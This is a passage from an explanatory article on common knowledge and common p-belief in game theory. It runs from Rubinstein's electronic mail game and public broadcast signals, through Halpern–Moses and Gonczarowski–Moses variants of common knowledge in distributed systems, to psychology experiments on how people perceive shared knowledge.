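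Now suppose that A learns the conditions and that the two computers are connected with a loss rate of 0.01. The probabilities are those of Morris's second example. 98% of the time, both generals know for certain that conditions are favourable, but favourable conditions are never common p-belief for any p above 0.4975. If A stays in camp when he knows that conditions are unfavourable, neither general can ever attack, so they do worse than if they had left the computers switched off.

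Oyama (2018) notes in *Review on Common Beliefs* that an event can have a probability as close to 1 as we like without ever being common 1/2-belief.

### What a high probability guarantees when p is low

Below one half, a high probability does guarantee common p-belief. In *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (1995), Kajii and Morris prove a bound that holds whatever information the players receive, provided they share a prior. For two players with the same p it is

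P(E is common p-belief) ≥ 1 − (1 − P(E)) × (1 − p)/(1 − 2p)

This bound applies to events that combine one condition per player, where each player knows whether his own condition holds. An example is "A's payoffs are as described, and so are B's", when each player knows his own payoffs. If such an event has probability 0.99 and p is 0.4, the fraction is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the event is common 0.4-belief with probability at least 0.97. For other events, Kajii and Morris have a weaker bound, which gives 0.90 with the same numbers.

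The bound comes from limiting how far doubt can spread. Suppose E fails with probability 0.01. In some situations where E is true, a player may still give it a probability below 0.4, and so give its failure more than 0.6. These situations are at most 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, as probable as the failures he cannot distinguish from them. His doubt may spread to the other player in the same way, and then back to him. In the worst case, the successive losses of probability are 0.01, 0.0067, 0.0044 and so on, which add up to 0.03. As p rises towards 1/2, the ratio rises towards 1 and the guarantee weakens. The guaranteed probability of common p-belief is 0.745 at p = 0.49, and there is no guarantee at p = 0.5. With more players, their values of p must add up to less than 1, so ten players with the same p would each need a p below 0.1.

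This helps explain why the generals stay in camp. In favourable conditions, staying is a best response if the other general is at least 1/3 likely to stay. Suppose that, with probability 0.99, both generals know they have these payoffs. By the bound, the payoffs are common 1/3-belief with probability at least 0.98, so there is an equilibrium in which both stay at least that often, however their information is arranged. Attacking is a best response only if the other general is at least 2/3 likely to attack, and a joint attack has no such guarantee. Game theorists call staying the risk-dominant equilibrium because it requires less confidence in the other player. Kajii and Morris show that in almost every two-player, two-action game with two strict equilibria, only the risk-dominant one survives every small amount of uncertainty about payoffs.

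### What counts as close to common knowledge

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, described his players as having "almost common knowledge", because a large finite number of statements of the form "A knows that B knows" are true. He concluded that this can be very different from common knowledge. His critics reply that the players were never close to common knowledge. They argue for comparing the players' whole information structures, meaning which situations each player can tell apart, instead of counting levels of knowledge in a single situation.

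In *Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information*, Monderer and Samet (1996) count two information structures as close only if, in every game, a small change to an equilibrium under one gives something very near an equilibrium under the other. This requires a very high probability that the players have common p-belief, with p near 1, that each player's information is nearly the same in both structures.

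One of their examples shows that it is not enough for each player's information to change very little. Chance picks a whole number, with numbers far from zero less likely, and each of two players learns only that it is one of two neighbouring numbers. The players' pairs overlap, like the rows of Rubinstein's table. A player can bet that the number is even or odd, winning 6 if correct, or cooperate and get 4 if the other player does too. A bet wins about 3 on average, so it is an equilibrium for both players always to cooperate.

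Now suppose that player 1 can tell a million from a million and one, but her information is otherwise unchanged. At a million she bets on "even" for a sure 6. Player 2 cannot tell a million from 999,999, so he now expects only about 2 from cooperating, and bets instead. That makes player 1 bet at the next pair, and the same reasoning repeats until neither player cooperates at any number, even though the change almost certainly makes no difference to what player 1 learns.

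Even a tiny error in what people observe can have this effect. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, consider two people who each read a number on a circular scale. If their readings always agree, any fact about the number is common knowledge between them whenever it is true. If the readings can differ by a very small random amount, no fact that rules out even a short stretch of the scale is common p-belief for any p above 1/2. Someone whose reading is at the edge of the excluded stretch assigns probability 1/2 to the other person's reading being inside it, and the same reasoning then applies to the neighbouring readings, all the way around the circle.

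Rubinstein's question about 17 on the screen suggests a reply. If people would attack at 17, as he expected, they treat that count much like common knowledge. In that case, a definition that puts the two far apart does not explain the conflict between theory and intuition, because it was designed to fit equilibrium behaviour, which Rubinstein did not expect of real people.

But the critics' measure does more than restate his theorem. The figure of 0.4975 depends only on the loss rate, and comparing it with the attack threshold correctly predicts which changes to the payoffs restore coordination. The measure also explains why a single message works better than an open-ended exchange, whereas counting levels of knowledge would wrongly rank the exchange higher.

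Camerer's experiment does not settle the dispute, because newcomers behaved as Rubinstein expected and experienced subjects did not.

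## How much coordination a public signal can secure

Rubinstein's generals can coordinate if their computers stop after one message, because the sender then has no missing reply to worry about. A broadcast extends this arrangement to larger groups. Nobody confirms receipt, so each hearer's confidence that the others heard it depends only on how the broadcast can fail.

### From two players to forty-two

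Suppose a scout broadcasts a signal only when conditions favour an attack. The signal reaches each of two players with probability 0.99, independently of the other. A player who hears it knows that conditions are favourable and is 99% sure that the other player has heard it too. This is above the attack threshold of 2/3, so attacking is the better choice if the other player attacks on hearing the signal. A player who hears nothing gives favourable conditions a probability below 0.01 and stays in camp. Both players therefore attack in 0.99², or about 98%, of favourable cases.

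Suppose there are n players, and anyone who attacks loses 2 unless all the others attack as well. A player who hears the signal assigns probability 0.99^(n − 1) to everyone else having heard it. This is 0.91 for ten players and 0.669 for 41. With 42 it drops to 0.662, just below the threshold, and the signal can no longer support an attack. Even with 41 players the arrangement is nearly worthless, because a hearer gains less than 0.01 on average by attacking, and in a third of favourable cases somebody misses the signal and the attack fails.

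The limit of 41 depends on how the signal fails and on how many players the attack needs:

| Arrangement | A hearer's confidence among 41 players | Largest group that can attack |
|---|---|---|
| Each player misses the signal independently | 0.67 | 41 |
| The same, but the scout broadcasts twice | 0.996 | 4,055 |
| The transmitter fails 0.9% of the time, and each receiver 0.1% | 0.96 | 406 |
| Only the transmitter can fail | 1 | no limit |
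| Each player misses the signal independently, but half the group is enough | almost 1 | no limit |

A second broadcast helps, whereas confirmations did not, because the scout sends it whether or not the first one arrived. (The figure assumes that the two broadcasts fail independently.)

When the transmitter fails, nobody hears the signal and nobody attacks, so the players miss an opportunity but suffer no losses. A player who hears the signal knows the transmitter worked, so only failures that affect some players and not others reduce that player's confidence that the rest heard it too.

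If coordination requires only half the group, a signal can work even when it misses many players. Suppose it reaches each of 100 players independently with probability 0.6. A player who hears it needs at least 49 of the other 99 to have heard it too, and the chance of this is about 0.99. If the signal reaches each player with probability 0.4, the chance is below 0.04. In a large group, coordination therefore depends on whether the signal reaches more than half the players on average.

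### Why a signal does not choose the outcome

These calculations assume that hearers expect other hearers to attack. If a hearer expects everyone else to ignore the signal, he would lose 2 by attacking alone, so he ignores it too. Everyone ignoring the signal is therefore also an equilibrium, however reliable the broadcast is, and would be even if the signal created exact common knowledge that conditions were favourable.

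One remedy is to broadcast advice about what to do. Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012), in *You Better Play 7*, tested this in a game where two players both do best by picking the highest number, but picking it is risky because the other may pick a lower one. Pairs changed at random over thirteen rounds. Some subjects saw the advice on their own screens without knowing whether others saw it, some also forwarded it to their partner and learned that the partner had read it, and some heard the experimenter read it aloud to everyone. All three methods improved coordination. Contrary to the experimenters' hypothesis, forwarding the advice worked better than announcing it, although only the announcement made it common knowledge.

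Private information can also leave the players with only one equilibrium. Morris and Shin studied games in which many players decide whether to attack a target of unknown strength, such as a currency peg. The attack succeeds if the share of players who join it is at least as large as the target's strength, measured on a scale where 1 means that everyone must join. All players see the same public estimate of this strength, with standard deviation σ, and each also has a private estimate with standard deviation τ. If the errors are normally distributed, the game has a single equilibrium for every possible public estimate exactly when

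τ ≤ 2.51 × σ²

If private estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the public one must have a standard deviation of at least 0.2 for there to be only one equilibrium. A more precise public estimate allows several equilibria, because players learn from it what everyone else is seeing as well as how strong the target is. They can then all attack or all hold back on the same evidence. Players also learn about the target from precise private estimates, but these give the group no shared number to coordinate on.

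Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested a game of this kind in 2004 with groups of 15 people. Under both public and private information, most subjects attacked once conditions passed a cut-off. Subjects with public information attacked somewhat more readily, but their behaviour was about as predictable, even though the theory allows more equilibria in their case.

### When the signal arrives at different times

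The broadcast example ignored timing, but even slight uncertainty about when messages arrive prevents new common knowledge from arising. Halpern and Moses argue that exact common knowledge is necessary only for exactly simultaneous action, and they define weaker states of knowledge for less demanding tasks.

Consider a channel that delivers every message to everyone, with at most δ seconds between the first and the last receipt. Whoever receives a message knows that everyone will have received it within δ seconds, and that each of them will know the same. To describe this state, Halpern and Moses replace "everyone knows" in the fixed-point equation with E^δ, which means that each person comes to know the fact at some point in an interval of length δ around the present. The weakest solution of

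X ≡ E^δ(φ and X)

is common knowledge of φ within δ. R2 and D2, who never attain common knowledge that R2 sent his message, have common knowledge of it within δ as soon as he sends it. The other weaker states have definitions of the same form:

| State | How it can arise | Joint action it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | Everyone learns the fact at the same instant | Everyone acts at the same instant |
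| Common knowledge within δ | Everyone receives a message within δ of each other | Everyone acts within δ of each other |
| Eventual common knowledge | Everyone receives a message sooner or later | Everyone acts sooner or later |
| Timestamped common knowledge | Everyone knows the fact at time T on their own clock | Everyone acts at T on their own clock |

Timestamps are often the most practical choice. Suppose messages take at most two seconds and the processors' clocks differ by at most three. At 12:00:00 on its own clock, R2 sends D2 an instruction to act at 12:00:05. The message arrives by 12:00:05 on D2's clock, so both can act at 12:00:05 on their own clocks and within three seconds of each other. This would be full common knowledge if the clocks agreed perfectly, and only eventual common knowledge if they could drift without limit but each eventually showed 12:00:05.

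A channel that always delivers but has no time limit can create eventual common knowledge, but Halpern and Moses prove that it cannot create common knowledge within any fixed δ, so it cannot coordinate actions that must all happen within, say, a minute of each other. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (2025) notes that Halpern, Moses and Waarts showed that optimal protocols for eventual agreement among processors, some of which may be faulty, require continual common knowledge, a more complex state than eventual common knowledge.

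If messages can get lost, none of this helps the two generals, who cannot guarantee even that if one attacks, the other eventually will. If every messenger gets through and the generals keep acknowledging each other forever, they eventually reach every finite order of mutual knowledge that A favours an attack, but A's preference never becomes eventual common knowledge. Halpern and Moses use this example to explain why they define the weaker states by fixed points rather than by lists.

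A lossy channel can create common knowledge within δ that a message has failed. Suppose two processors, R2 and D2, have synchronised clocks, and each sends "OK" every second for as long as all the other's earlier messages have arrived on time. If a message goes missing, the processor that expected it stops sending, and the other notices a second later. They can therefore guarantee that they will shut down within a second of each other after a loss, but not that they will start something within a second of each other in response to messages that got through.

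### When it is safe to act as if common knowledge held

People sometimes want to treat a fact as common knowledge even though it is not. Suppose R2 does this as soon as he sends his message, and D2 does it as soon as the message arrives. R2 is wrong for up to δ seconds, because D2 may not have the message yet. Halpern and Moses compare this to a database with copies at several sites. The sites record a new transaction at slightly different times, which leaves a "window of vulnerability" in which their records differ until every site has recorded it.

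Halpern and Moses call such assumptions internally knowledge consistent if nobody ever observes anything that contradicts them. More precisely, the assumptions must all be true throughout some set of possible courses of events, and every history a participant could have must also occur somewhere in that set. For the muddy children, this is the set in which they all understand their father's words at the same instant. The assumption fits each child's experience as long as no child finds out that another understood slightly sooner.

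The assumption is no longer safe if the children can discover the gap, for instance by racing to press a buzzer. Processors that must act during the window may also act inconsistently. Because the condition concerns only what participants can observe, it does not rule out harm that none of them would notice. It is a good test of whether a simplified model will mislead them, but a designer still has to check what could go wrong while they are mistaken.

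### Common knowledge without simultaneity

Gonczarowski and Moses keep the infinite chain of knowledge but don't require everyone to enter it at the same instant. They consider what each person knows when some event in her own experience occurs. Suppose two people have no shared clock, and one sends the other a note by a carrier pigeon that always arrives but takes between seven and eight hours. On the traditional definition, the note's content never becomes common knowledge. On the new one, it is common knowledge between the sender as she releases the bird and the receiver as it lands. When she releases it, she knows that he will know, when it lands, that she knew the note's content at release, and so on.

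To apply the definition, one chooses for each person an event she always notices. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that if at least one of these events guarantees that a fact is true, the fact is common knowledge at the chosen events if and only if the events co-occur. That is, in every possible history, either all of them happen, possibly at different times, or none does. Timestamped common knowledge is in effect a special case, where each person's event is her clock showing T.

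The April 2024 version of their paper applies this to a family of games with 100 periods. In one of them, A must attack by period 49 and B by period 99, and a failed attack is infinitely costly. Only A observes whether conditions are favourable, and A's messages take 50 or 51 periods to arrive. In the best equilibrium, A sends the news at once and attacks before B has heard anything, which is safe because the message is certain to reach B in time for him to attack. In another of the games, a message from A may take anything from 1 to 100 periods, so A has to wait until B confirms that it has arrived before attacking. Gonczarowski and Moses show that in the best equilibrium of every game in the family, each player attacks as soon as he reaches his part of common knowledge, as they define it, that conditions are favourable and that both can still act in time.

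The new definition also preserves a consequence of the old one. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same prior, and the probabilities they now assign to an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Gonczarowski and Moses prove the same for their definition, provided that the event does not depend on when one asks. Otherwise, a sender who writes on a rainy Monday could be certain that it is raining "today", while a receiver who reads the letter on a sunny Tuesday is certain that it is not.

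In Halpern and Moses's original framework, the sending of the pigeon's note is already eventual common knowledge, so the redefinition does not make any new joint action possible. It does identify when each person can safely act, which "eventually" does not. It does not help when the bird might be shot down, because sending and receiving then no longer co-occur. Gonczarowski and Moses do not regard this as a defect, since the usual consequences of common knowledge also fail in the electronic mail game. When failure causes a finite loss, they replace common knowledge with common p-belief, modified in the same way.

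### How people respond to public events

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, tested whether people treat public announcements differently from private messages. They ran four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In one scenario, the subject is a baker who can make dinner rolls for a small, safe profit or hot dog buns for a larger one. The buns pay off only if a butcher makes hot dogs, which he does only when their price is high. The Association for Psychological Science (APS), in *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, gives the approximate results:

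| What the baker knows | Share who made buns |
|---|---|
| A messenger told her the high price, but not the butcher | about 10% |
| The messenger told both, but the butcher does not know that she knows | just under half |
| The butcher also knows that she knows, but not that she knows he was told | just under half |
| A loudspeaker announced the price to both | about 90% |

A butcher who does not know the price has no reason to make hot dogs, so the first row does not test reasoning about knowledge. The comparison between the messenger and the loudspeaker is more informative. An extra level of knowledge made little difference, while a public announcement roughly doubled the number who took the risk. But if a cautious butcher needs to know that the baker knows, nearly half the subjects in the second row took too much risk.

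*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports three experiments in which 802 people also tried to coordinate with even shallow mutual knowledge, despite heavy penalties for failure. This fits Rubinstein's guess about how people would act with 17 on the screen, but it means that people may trust a signal that is much less public than they think.

Neither result shows what people were thinking. A public event might just trigger an urge to coordinate, much as the full moon prompts corals to release their eggs and sperm together. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, therefore asked people directly what characters in a story knew about each other. In their first study, 60 people read stories about events such as a car crash that two neighbours, Edward and Sally, either saw together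 or learned about separately. When the neighbours saw the crash together, readers' average confidence that Edward knew of it was 88 on a 100-point scale. Their confidence that he held beliefs about Sally's beliefs fell only slightly with depth, from 76 at two levels to 73 at six.

Nobody can follow a sentence with 18 levels of "she knows that he knows", so the researchers asked participants whether such a belief would be justified. After a public event, 63% thought so, compared with 23% when only one neighbour knew that the other knew. In the second study, 57 people watched animations of two security guards who see someone spill coffee. When the guards could see each other, 90% thought the belief justified, compared with 18% when neither guard knew that the other had seen the spill.

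Most people thus seem to infer unlimited levels of knowledge from a public event without working through each level. They also infer levels that don't exist. When neither guard knew about the other, viewers still rated their confidence that the guards held beliefs about each other's beliefs at 30 to 36, when the correct answer was close to zero. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the studies, crediting a character with one level of knowledge too many until the third noticed.
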